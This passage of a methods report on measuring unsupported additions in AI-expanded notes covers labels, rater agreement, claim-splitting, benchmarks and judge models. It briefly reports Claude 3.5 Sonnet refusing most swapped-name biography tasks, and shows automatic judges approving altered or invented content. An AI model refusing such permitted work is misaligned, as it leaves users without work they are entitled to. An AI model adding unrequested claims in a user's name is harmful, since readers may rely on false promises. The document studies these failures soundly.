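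Length needs the same control. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the number of words requested. The share of facts they could confirm from Wikipedia or a web search fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably and moved on to less reliable ones. Early mistakes did not spread through the text.

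A model expanding private notes runs out of supported claims much sooner. The boiler notes contain five points. If each point supports one claim and a full page contains 25 different claims, precision cannot exceed 20%. A test should therefore include both a length that the notes can fill and one that is too long for them.

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for length. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared answers to 50 questions, each answered in one short sentence, at no set length, and in detail. The short answers looked more faithful, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. The adjustment is fair when comparing two models that write at different lengths, but misleading when judging what the reader receives, because a resident reads the whole notice and ten additions do more harm than one. Reporting the number of additions alongside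 precision avoids this problem.

### A human baseline

People also add unrequested content. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) examined conversations in which people were supposed to base their replies on a source text, and classed about three-quarters of a sample of 4,000 replies as hallucinated. The replies included opinions and outside facts, some true and some false. A model's count of additions is therefore hard to interpret without a count from human writers who expanded the same notes, with the same request and length.

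The human writers must also have no more information than the model is given. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts found 286 unsupported items in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 summaries by a model. But the experts checked every summary against one section of the hospital record, while the doctors could also use what they knew about the patient from elsewhere. Many of the "unsupported" items in the doctors' summaries may therefore have been correct.

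For the boiler notes, a fair baseline would be expansions written by people who have never seen the building. An expansion by the manager, who wrote the notes, would also help show how much the author fills in from memory. The people labelling the texts should not know which ones a model wrote.

### A set of labels

The labels below combine Barik's types of addition and Wadensjö's renditions with the general terms for notes and expansions. The combined set is not an established standard, and nobody has measured how consistently people apply it.

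| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The notes state the claim | "An engineer will come on Friday." |
| Explicitation | The notes leave the claim unstated, but no sensible reader of them would doubt it | "The engineer is coming about the boiler." |
| Added qualifier | A word or phrase changes the tone or degree of a point in the notes | "We are deeply sorry." |
| Added link | The claim gives a cause, purpose or consequence that the notes do not give | "The boiler failed because of a faulty pump." |
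| Elaboration | The claim adds a detail to one of the user's points | "An engineer will come on Friday morning." |
| Standalone new point | An editor could delete the claim without losing anything from the notes | "Portable heaters are available from the office." |
| Distortion | The expansion changes the meaning of a point in the notes | "Flat 14 has no hot water." |
| Omission | A point in the notes is missing from the expansion | Nothing about calling Dana |

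For each claim in the expansion, the rater looks for the note it came from. If there is one, the rater checks whether the claim changes the note's meaning and then whether it adds anything. If there isn't, the claim is a standalone new point, unless it follows so plainly from the notes that it counts as explicitation. To find omissions, the rater makes a second pass, checking whether each note appears in the expansion.

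Explicitation is the hardest label to define. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a study of implied meaning, uses two helpful tests. A reader must be able to reasonably infer the claim from the text, and the inference must rely on shared context because the text doesn't express the claim directly. Explicitations count as supported, but they have a separate label so that a stricter researcher can recalculate precision with them counted as unsupported.

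Other label sets group additions differently. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations across several tasks, has one category for unsupported details, including added attributes, recommendations, purposes and causes, and another for promotional or sentimental wording. Causes should have their own label in expansions because notes contain so few conjunctions.

Most of Mohammadi's rules for borderline claims also suit expansions. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning is not an addition, but changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all" changes the meaning and would be a distortion in the set above. A hedged claim such as "hot water should be back on Friday" still counts. Mohammadi does not count advice as a claim unless it states a fact, but this rule works less well for a notice, because a model that tells residents to switch off their radiators is giving them an instruction in the manager's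 name.

### Permission, truth and cost

The label describes how the claim relates to the notes. Further marks record whether the addition matters. One records whether it is permitted, and the rater should name the basis, such as the wording of the request or the conventions of a notice. Another records whether it is true, which will often be "unknown" until somebody asks the author.

The third is how much harm the addition could do if it were wrong. An unsupported adjective usually does little harm because nobody acts on it, but a promise can do much more. *One note in three* (2026) audited three AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. In one consultation, the clinician asked only whether a previous clinician had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the patient was counselled about them in that appointment. A later clinician who relied on the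 note might not discuss the risks. Omissions need a harm rating as well. Another note left out the patient's allergy status, although the patient had given it when asked and the clinician was prescribing a drug.

The boiler notice contains nine claims and one omission:

| Claim | Label | Permitted? | True? | Cost if wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are sorry | Supported | | | |
| The boiler failed on Tuesday night | Supported | | | |
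| A faulty pump caused the failure | Added link | No | Unknown until the engineer looks | Medium: it may blame the wrong party |
| 14 flats have no hot water | Supported | | | |
| Those are all the flats in the block | Explicitation (unsure) | | Ask the manager | Low |
| An engineer will come on Friday | Supported | | | |
| The visit will be in the morning | Elaboration | No | Check the booking | Medium: residents may plan around it |
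| Hot water should return the same day | Standalone new point | No | Unknown until Friday | High: residents will read it as a promise |
| The office has portable heaters | Standalone new point | No | Ask the manager | High: someone may rely on one |
| Residents with problems should call Dana | Omission | | | High: they have nobody to call |

The word "all" is the hard case because the manager's note, "14 flats, no hot water", could mean that the block has 14 flats or that 14 out of, say, 20 are affected. The notes mention no other flats, so "explicitation" is the more reasonable label, but only the manager can confirm it.

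On that reading, the notes support five of the nine claims, so precision is 56%. If the rater counts "all" as an addition, precision falls to 44% (four of nine). If the rater doesn't treat "all" as a separate claim, precision is 50% (four of eight). Recall is 80% in each case because the notice contains four of the five points. The labelling of one word can therefore change the precision of a short text by 11 percentage points, so a test needs many sets of notes for small differences in precision to be meaningful.

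### MirageBench's four labels

The closest large-scale example of this kind of labelling is MirageBench, which Sun, Zhang and Sheng built to test personalised writing from user profiles (*The Personalization Mirage*, 2026). Models must write a finished text from very little information, as they do when expanding notes, although MirageBench does not test note expansion itself. They see three facts about an invented user, such as a job, a recent climbing trip and a cat that knocked over some coffee. There are 150 such users and six tasks, including a dating profile, a letter of recommendation and a description of the user's home.

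A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave each claim about the user one of four labels. A *grounded* claim restates one of the three facts, and a *reasonable* claim goes one common-sense step further. A *stereotype* claim relies on a group association, such as that a software engineer has a modern flat. A *fabricated* claim has no basis in the facts. Sun and colleagues add the rates of the last two to get the rate of "over-inference".

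"Grounded" is close to "supported", but "reasonable" is broader than "explicitation". Sun and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that someone who was still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl. In an expansion, that would be an addition, because one late night does not establish a habit. Their other two labels classify unsupported claims by the source of the guess, whereas the labels for expansions describe its effect on the text. "Friday morning" and the heaters would probably both be "fabricated" in MirageBench, although correcting one means deleting a word and correcting the other means deleting a sentence. MirageBench also has no label for omissions, because a dating profile need not mention everything about a person.

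Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the average rate of over-inference was 41.6%. The models ranged from 35.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%. The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 48.2% |
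| What stresses the user most | 22.0% | 39.8% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 40.0% | 27.0% |

The letter is the closest of these to expanding notes. Letters of recommendation usually praise specific achievements, but the three casual facts contained none, so the models wrote that the user had mentored junior colleagues or shown exceptional leadership. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models seem much better at judging what the facts support than their letters suggest.

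The models were less reliable at checking their own texts. The judge tended to find the most over-inference in texts by the models that reported the least, though with only 12 models this could be chance.

These rates are probably higher than a neutral request would produce. The instructions told every model to be "specific and personalized", and the request for a letter added "Make it convincing". No version told the models to stay within the facts. The judge also ignored what the task implied, so a claim that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated even though the user had just asked for a weekend itinerary. A separate label for additions the task permitted would have distinguished such claims from the invented achievements.

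### Measuring agreement between raters

To check the judge, Sun and colleagues had one person label 400 of the claims, 100 from each of the judge's four categories, without seeing the judge's labels.

| Human label | Judge: grounded | Judge: reasonable | Judge: stereotype | Judge: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 99 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 109 |
| Reasonable | 1 | 79 | 3 | 0 | 83 |
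| Stereotype | 0 | 5 | 85 | 4 | 94 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 9 | 9 | 96 | 114 |

They agreed on 99 + 79 + 85 + 96 = 359 claims, or 89.75%. But two raters who chose labels at random would sometimes agree too. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both raters would pick the same label if each kept their own overall proportions but assigned labels at random. The probability that both would pick "grounded" is 109/400 × 100/400, or about 0.068. Adding the probabilities for all four labels gives 0.25. Kappa is therefore (0.8975 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.863, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

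That is high, but the disagreements are not spread evenly. In 20 of the 41 disagreements in the table, one rater accepted a claim that the other counted as over-inference. The human was stricter in 14 of those 20, so the judge probably undercounts over-inference slightly. The comparison used only one human rater, so it doesn't measure whether two humans would agree with each other.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all claims get the same label. In *SimInter* (2026), which tests simulated users, pairs of raters agreed on about 90% of claims when judging whether each was broadly supported, yet their kappas were only 0.11 to 0.37. If two raters each mark 95% of claims as supported, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better. Researchers should report the raw agreement and the full table of labels along with kappa.

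### Why raters split over what is implied

Raters agree fairly easily on whether a text answers a question or contains an outright invention, but they disagree much more about claims that go slightly beyond the source. Mohammadi and a judge model agreed on 28 of 30 answers (κ = 0.89) using a scheme with no label for a correct answer that included an unsupported claim. When that label was added, agreement on a new sample fell to 18 of 30 (κ = 0.45). More detailed rules raised it only to 20 of 30, or 22 with a stronger judge.

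*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop in agreement among human annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.748 for the clearest categories, "consistent" and "unwanted", but 0.58 when the annotators also had to pick out "questionable" content. All the summaries were difficult ones on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so annotators would probably agree more on ordinary texts. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), an audit of an AI-written memoir, traced most of the raters' disagreements to a label that depended on an undefined "setting".

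Clear examples are easier to label. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, the majority of six experts agreed with the intended label for 94% of implied claims. But a majority can hide individual disagreement, and these examples had an intended label, whereas users don't write notes with a label in mind.

Labelling additions is hard because what a text implies depends on what the reader already knows. Everyone will accept that the engineer is coming about the boiler. Most people would also assume that the engineer will try to repair it during that visit, and some would assume that there will be hot water afterwards. Each inference is a small step from the last, and the notes don't show where to stop. A rater who is familiar with boilers might stop earlier than one who isn't, because they know that engineers often have to order a part.

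Better instructions can reduce this disagreement but not remove it, so raters should also record when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), alpha was 0.68 for claims on which no annotator reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. If the notes are real, the person who wrote them can settle many of the uncertain cases. Discussion between raters also helps, but Bao and colleagues found that agreement could be as low as 0 before their annotators compared views. A study should therefore report agreement from both before and after the discussion.

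Labelling additions by hand takes time. The two medical experts in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* each spent 30 hours labelling 100 doctor-written summaries. They agreed on only about half of the unsupported items, and resolving their differences took another six hours.

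## Counting additions automatically

Researchers who compare many models usually have a judge model do most of the labelling. The common method is to split a text into short claims and check each one against a source. It became popular in 2023 with FActScore, which checks facts in model-written biographies. Automating this work saves time and money. *Factuality*, a set of lecture slides (O'Connor, 2025), reports that people took about 25 minutes to check three biographies and that checking 6,500 texts by hand would have cost $26,000.

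FActScore compares a biography with outside sources. To count additions, a judge model needs only the notes and the expansion.

### The steps and the scores

1. Split the notes into separate points. The boiler notes have five.
2. Split the expansion into claims. A model rewrites each sentence as one or more short statements that make sense on their own, replacing words such as "it" with what they refer to. It usually sees the neighbouring sentences too.
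3. Remove duplicates, so that repeating a supported claim can't raise the score.
4. Check each claim against the notes to find additions and distortions.
5. Check each note against the expansion to find omissions.
6. Compute the scores.

The last step uses these formulas:

- Precision = supported claims in the expansion ÷ all claims in the expansion
- Recall = notes that appear in the expansion ÷ all notes
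- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If "all" does not count as a separate claim, the boiler notice has the same scores as in the hand labelling, with precision of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 and recall of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.62. The notice has four additions in 45 words, or about 8.9 per 100 words.

### Why no single score is enough

A count of additions needs to be paired with a separate measure of whether the text serves its purpose. Pasting the five notes into an email would give perfect precision, perfect recall and no additions, but residents would receive the note "say sorry" instead of an apology. In their tests, He and colleagues included a similar baseline that joined the input claims together, which satisfied the rule against adding or omitting anything. A separate judge model rated how well each text followed the user's instruction,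 on a scale from 1 to 5. The joined claims averaged 2.01, while texts from an ordinary small model averaged 3.75.

Measuring precision alone also rewards saying very little. A notice that read only "An engineer will come on Friday" would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found the same problem in models' explanations of Formula 1 strategy. The models had to explain decisions, such as when a driver changed tyres, using only the supplied race data. Because the data determined every relevant fact, Santillana could measure recall exactly. The results below are for explanations in Portuguese. The last column multiplies the average number of claims by the share of claims without support.

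| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per text | Unsupported claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.7 | 2.2 |

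Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1, because it left out more than half of the relevant facts. Claude had the highest F1 despite having the lowest precision, but its explanations were the longest, and each contained about four times as many unsupported claims as Grok's. A person who has to find and delete additions before sending a text might well prefer Grok, despite its lower F1.

The rate per 100 words has a different weakness, which is that it can change even when the text is no more or less misleading. Suppose the boiler notice had 15 more words: "We know how inconvenient this is, and we thank you for your patience and understanding." If the pipeline ignores the sentence as a polite convention, the rate falls from 8.9 to 6.7, although the notice still contains the unsupported details about the pump, the morning, the same-day repair and the heaters. If the pipeline counts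 the sentence as two unsupported claims, the rate rises to 10 and precision falls to 0.40.

Researchers also average F1 in different ways. He and colleagues compute it for each text before averaging. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) first averages precision and recall over the sampled data and then combines the averages into one F1. Suppose one text has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, but combining the averages gives 0.60, which hides how poorly each text scored.

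### How finely to split the text

The simplest unit is the sentence. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score summaries in three ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of sentences without a factual error, *completeness* is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and *conciseness* is the share of sentences that contain at least one key fact. With the notes as the key facts, the boiler notice would score 25% for faithfulness, because only the sentence about the 14 flats has no additions. It would score 80% for completeness and 75% for conciseness, because the sentence about heaters contains nothing from the notes.

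A conciseness score is useful because it identifies whole sentences that an editor can delete. But a sentence-level faithfulness score doesn't measure how much of a sentence is wrong, so a sentence with one added word scores the same as one that is entirely invented. In the FActScore tests, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

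Smaller units locate additions more precisely, but they can change the score of an unchanged text:

| How the pipeline treats the boiler notice | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps details with the main claim; a note counts only if a claim matches it exactly | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Keeps details with the main claim; a note counts if a claim contains it | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
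| Separates the added details from the manager's points | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Also splits the manager's points into the smallest parts | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the top two rows, "An engineer will come on Friday morning" counts as one claim, so the word "morning" makes all of it unsupported. In the bottom row, "The boiler failed on Tuesday night" counts as three claims: it failed, on Tuesday, at night. All three have support, so precision rises even though the text has not improved. F1 for the same 45 words ranges from 0.36 to 0.73, so scores from two splitters are not comparable.

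Splitting can also hide an addition. Suppose the notes are "cost up" and "project stopped", and the expansion is "The project stopped because costs had risen." A splitter might turn this into "costs rose" and "the project stopped". The notes support both claims, so precision is perfect, but the judge never receives the invented causal link. The splitter therefore needs an instruction to list each cause, purpose or consequence as a separate claim. Even then, the judge may miss errors in these links. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly identified only 19.4% of such errors, compared with 50.2% for material from outside the source.

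Small fragments also lose their context. O'Connor reproduces worked examples that one fact-checking system gives to its splitter. One example turns "almost two decades of community requests" into "two decades of community requests", dropping "almost". Another lists "The most significant of these is in Germany" as a separate fact, without saying what "these" are. A model that imitates these examples will probably make more such mistakes.

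Several methods can reduce the errors caused by splitting claims into fragments. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a version of its fact-checker that rechecks each fragment alongside the full claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) checks the splitter by testing whether the fragments together still support the original text. In the stopped-project example, "costs rose" and "the project stopped" should fail that test because they leave out the causal link.

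*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but scores its parts separately. The system stores a core statement with any number of qualifiers, such as a date or a cause, and the judge marks which part is wrong. "An engineer will come on Friday morning" would have a core and two qualifiers, so it would count as three units, with two supported. The system also counts a repeated qualifier only once. In the paper's example, a sentence about two trophies Ronaldo won at Corinthians would otherwise count the club twice.

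TriQua's gain over simpler splitters was small. Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human scores for 157 biographies. With the largest Qwen model, the average gap was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for a system that reduces text to three-part statements, and 9.0 for one that keeps qualifiers inside whole sentences. Different splitting errors may partly cancel out over a long biography, but this is much less likely in a four-sentence notice.

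An evaluation can also skip the splitter. In Mohammadi's tests with planted gaps, the judge model reads the whole answer and gives one verdict for each part of the question. One of the six verdicts is for a part that the model answered correctly from the material but with an unsupported claim attached. For the boiler notes, the judge could give "engineer Fri" a similar verdict, because the notice conveys it and adds "morning". This avoids the problems with fragments, but it doesn't count the claims added to each part. A point unrelated to any note, such as the heaters, would also need a separate check.

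### What counts as support

The strictest test is equivalence, where a claim is supported only if it means the same as something in the notes. A looser test is entailment, where the claim only has to follow from the notes. In O'Connor's example, "I saw a red cat" entails "I saw a cat". The reverse does not hold, since the cat might be black.

Because entailment works in one direction, the two checks in the pipeline have to run in opposite directions. Precision requires the notes to entail each claim in the expansion, and recall requires the expansion to entail each note. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* defines the two measures this way. "An engineer will come on Friday morning" passes the recall check because it entails the manager's note, but it fails the precision check because the note doesn't entail "morning". A vague statement such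 as "Some flats have no hot water" passes the precision check because the notes entail it, but it fails the recall check because it doesn't entail that there are 14 of them.

He and colleagues formally define a claim as supported if it is equivalent to one of the input claims. In practice, their judge model only checks whether the input supports the claim, and it may combine several input claims to do so. A sentence that merges two notes can therefore count as supported even though it matches no single note.

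Neither test handles explicitation well. "The engineer is coming about the boiler" does not mean the same as any of the manager's notes, and the notes do not strictly entail it, because the engineer could be coming to fix the lift. The judge's instructions should therefore allow claims that any reader of the notes would take for granted, and should include examples of claims that go too far.

A pipeline built to extract factual claims may miss greetings and opinions. In an example from He and colleagues, an explanation of why beetroot is red ends by comparing its pigment to a superhero's cape. The extractor lists four facts about pigments and omits the comparison. It is sensible to omit a figure of speech, or a greeting such as "I hope you are well". But the same extractor might also omit "The contractor has done an excellent job", which would attribute an opinion to the manager, possibly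 an awkward one.

An extractor limited to facts about the world could also skip the apology. The boiler notice would then have seven claims, three of them supported, and a precision of 0.43 instead of 0.50. The apology should count, since the manager asked for it. A workable rule for expansions is to extract every statement, promise, request and opinion that a reader would attribute to the user, and to mark conventional phrases as permitted additions instead of deleting them. Researchers can then calculate precision with and without those phrases.

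Some systems put uncheckable statements in a separate category. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which tests image captions, classes "the style is reminiscent of 1980s graffiti" as interpretive and excludes it from the precision score. This suits captions, because the reader can look at the picture, but an interpretation is still an addition in a text that somebody will sign.

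All these scores give every claim the same weight, so a notice with four harmless adjectives could have the same precision as one with a false repair date and invented heaters. One remedy is to weight each addition by severity, for example 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high. With the ratings from the hand-labelled table, the boiler notice's additions would total 14, because the pump and the morning are medium and the other two are high. Four harmless adjectives would total 4. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes a related approach to omissions, with a version of recall that accounts for each fact's importance. The weights are arbitrary, so the unweighted counts should appear next to the weighted totals.

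### PIC-Bench

PIC-Bench ("PIC" stands for "precise information control"), which He and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, applies the pipeline to their task of writing a text from an instruction and a list of claims. One instruction is "Generate a factual biography about Donald Featherstone". Featherstone designed the pink plastic flamingo, and one of the claims is that he kept 57 of them on his back lawn.

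In the full setting, the prompt tells the model to include exactly all of the claims, "no more, no fewer", and the score is F1. In the partial setting, the model may choose any claims that help but may not add new ones, and the score is precision. The benchmark has eight tasks and 1,211 samples. GPT-4o's results show how much they vary:

| Task | Setting | Samples | Average number of input claims | GPT-4o's score | GPT-4o's perfect outputs |
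|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from Wikipedia entries | Full | 183 | 50.5 | 91.9 | 7.7% |
| Short biographies of famous people | Full | 111 | 20.1 | 94.0 | 27.0% |
| The same biographies with the names swapped | Full | 111 | 20.1 | 74.6 | 0.9% |
| Answers to history questions | Full | 158 | 19.2 | 96.1 | 37.3% |
| Simple explanations of complex topics | Full | 146 | 12.5 | 93.9 | 47.3% |
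| Answers to specialists' questions | Full | 152 | 13.5 | 92.7 | 47.4% |
| Answers based on long documents | Partial | 150 | 63.5 | 87.4 | 51.3% |
| Summaries of BBC articles | Partial | 200 | 30.6 | 93.0 | 84.0% |

He and colleagues had GPT-4o mini split existing reference texts into claims for the full setting, and source documents for the partial setting. The input therefore consists of complete, self-contained sentences without contradictions or duplicates, and in the full setting there are enough of them to fill the requested text. Real notes are shorter, less clear and often too few for the length the user asks for. If a model adds claims even in these tests, it will probably add more when it expands real notes.

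The same small model extracted claims from the outputs and judged them, which cost less than $7 for each open model tested. The twelve existing models that He and colleagues ran ranged from open ones with about 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the full setting, GPT-4o had the highest average F1 (90.5), followed by Llama 3.3 70B (82.5). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 69.4.

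Claude's low average comes largely from the task with swapped names, which asks for texts such as a biography of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell as the author of *War and Peace*. Claude usually refused to write them and scored 1.0 out of 100 on this task, compared with an average of 83.0 on the other five full-setting tasks. A refusal is a different problem from an addition, because a user who supplies false claims about a famous person may be making a mistake, writing fiction or spreading misinformation.

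The best-known result, that even the leading models "still hallucinate against user-provided input in over 70% of generations", counts omissions as well as additions. It comes from the proportion of outputs with a perfect F1, which requires both perfect recall and perfect precision. On average, only 27.9% of GPT-4o's outputs in the full setting were perfect, so about 72% had at least one error. A biography that uses 49 of its 50 claims and adds nothing would count as a failure. He and colleagues also found that open models tended to be cautious and leave things out, especially in the biographies with about 50 claims.

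A perfect score also becomes less likely as the list grows. Suppose a model includes each input claim correctly 98% of the time and each claim it writes has a 98% chance of being supported. If these chances are independent and the output has as many claims as the input, a text with 12 input claims will be perfect about 62% of the time, and one with 50 about 13%. A single mistake by the judge model can also prevent a perfect score. GPT-4o's F1 was above 90 on both the long biographies and the simple explanations, but 7.7% of the biographies were perfect, compared with 47.3% of the explanations.

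The swapped names have less effect on the overall result. Without the task that contains them, GPT-4o's share of perfect outputs rises to 33%, so about two-thirds still contain an error. Showing the model two worked examples had a similarly small effect, raising the share across all six tasks from 27.9% to 30.4%.

The partial setting gives a cleaner estimate of additions because it doesn't count omissions. In this setting, 67.7% of GPT-4o's outputs and 65.2% of Claude's had perfect precision, so about a third contained at least one claim that the judge found unsupported. The tasks involve summarising and answering questions, not expanding notes, but the prompt included an instruction not to introduce anything new.

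All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Santillana's Formula 1 test used several newer ones, and 10% to 18% of the claims in their English explanations still lacked support from the data. The share rose with more open requests, and about half of DeepSeek's claims lacked support when it summarised a whole race instead of explaining one decision. The tasks differ too much from PIC-Bench's to compare the results directly, but the problem had clearly not disappeared by mid-2026.

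### Cheaper measures

Splitting a text into claims and judging each one takes many calls to a language model. Counting shared words takes much less computation but is far too crude. Even the 30-word notice without additions shares only 12 words with the notes, partly because it spells out short forms such as "Tue". *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* scored captions from 14 models by word overlap and then by having a judge model check each claim. Qwen3.5-4B came last by word overlap but first according to the judge. Longer captions did worse on word overlap partly because they used more words that the reference captions lacked, even when those words were correct.

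*Embeddings* compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. A fall in similarity shows that the expansion has moved away from the notes, but not what was added. It can't distinguish an addition from an omission, because the score is the same whichever text comes first.

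Invented details also tend to be on topic. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared models' descriptions of people with correct descriptions. Average similarity was 0.88 when the model recognised the person and 0.80 when it did not, and the scores overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate the two groups. An invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one, just as the sentence about portable heaters fits in a notice about a broken boiler.

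Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set the cut-off on an embedding measure to catch about 95% of the false answers in HaluEval, a benchmark of answers written by ChatGPT. At that setting, the measure also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught just 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimated that the embedding measure would still flag about 78% of correct answers if it caught only as many false ones as the judge did.

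However, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for 10,000 questions from the same benchmark. Cosine similarity separated true from false answers with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.748 for an entailment model, because the false answers were very different from the correct ones. The two studies used different embedding models, so the result may depend heavily on the set-up. Sinha's measure also worked almost perfectly when the false answers came from a different question. These errors are obvious, so detecting them is only weak evidence that a measure would detect the added word "morning".

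Entailment classifiers are small models that label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If one text is the notes and the other is a claim from the expanded text, "neutral" suggests an addition and "contradiction" a distortion. On 2,246 news summaries, Song and colleagues found that one such classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgements of faithfulness, the same as their own method using GPT-4. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, had a correlation of almost zero. But the classifier gave only one score per summary, so it didn't show which sentence was wrong.

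Results elsewhere are much weaker. In Sinha's test, a single classifier flagged every correct answer, and a combination of two flagged 57% of them. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, looked for unsupported content in simplified scientific texts. Their entailment classifier was right 35% of the time, compared with 74% for a judge model. A classifier that never saw the source texts reached 91%, but the reported figures imply that about nine in ten of the texts contained unsupported content, so flagging every text would have done about as well.

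Developers usually train these classifiers on complete sentences, so notes such as "engineer Fri" are harder for them to handle. Rewriting the notes as full sentences before the comparison should help, but a person should do or check this, since a model might add content while rewriting.

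## Checking whether the automatic judge is right

A judge model checking an expansion can accept an addition as supported (a *miss*) or flag a supported claim as an addition (a *false alarm*). Misses make the writing model look more faithful than it is, and false alarms make it look less faithful. *Sensitivity* is the share of real additions that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of supported claims that it accepts. Anyone who reports a rate of additions from a judge model should also report its sensitivity and specificity.

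### Why judges miss additions

To detect a distortion, a judge only has to find the note that conflicts with the claim. An addition may not conflict with any note, so the judge has to check them all and conclude that none supports it. Demir and Canbaz (2026) measured the difference in *When Citations Mislead?*, using 3,396 claims about decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. Seven models each received a full decision and one claim about it. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address.

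Much of that gap comes from one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Without it, the averages are 4.3% and 9.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, accepting 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, but it may have had an advantage because Demir and Canbaz used it to help build the test.

Judges also rely on what they learned in training. One claim described an appeal in a case about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, yet at least six of the seven models wrongly accepted the claim. The description was legally correct, but the task was to check it against the decision. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) similarly found that judges marking answers against a supplied reference tended to ignore it when it conflicted with what they had learned.

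Models are trained on text in which pumps fail and engineers often come in the morning, so both details in the boiler notice will look plausible to an automatic judge.

### The same change in a rewritten passage

Rewording the surrounding text makes a change harder to catch. *Same Change, Different Meaning*, by Aliaksei Kaliutau, tests this by showing judges the same altered sentence in two settings. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 short passages on different topics. Forty changes affected modality (whether something may, will or must happen), 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 made an approximate figure exact.

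In the bare version, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In the rewrite, Google's Gemma 4 31B was told to reword every other sentence but copy the altered one exactly. A third test used the same rewrites and added a short checklist to the judge's instructions. Four judges compared each version with the source and decided whether it preserved the meaning. They should have rejected every altered passage, but they approved many:

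| Judge | Bare change | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The totals differ because some calls produced no usable verdict. Among passages with a verdict in both versions, DeepSeek's false approval rate rose by 60.0 percentage points in the rewrite and fell by 76.0 with the checklist. Gemma's rose by 35.1 points and fell by 54.5, Qwen's rose by 34.2 and fell by 34.2, and GLM's rose by 23.3 and fell by 24.0. No passage's verdict changed in the opposite direction in either comparison.

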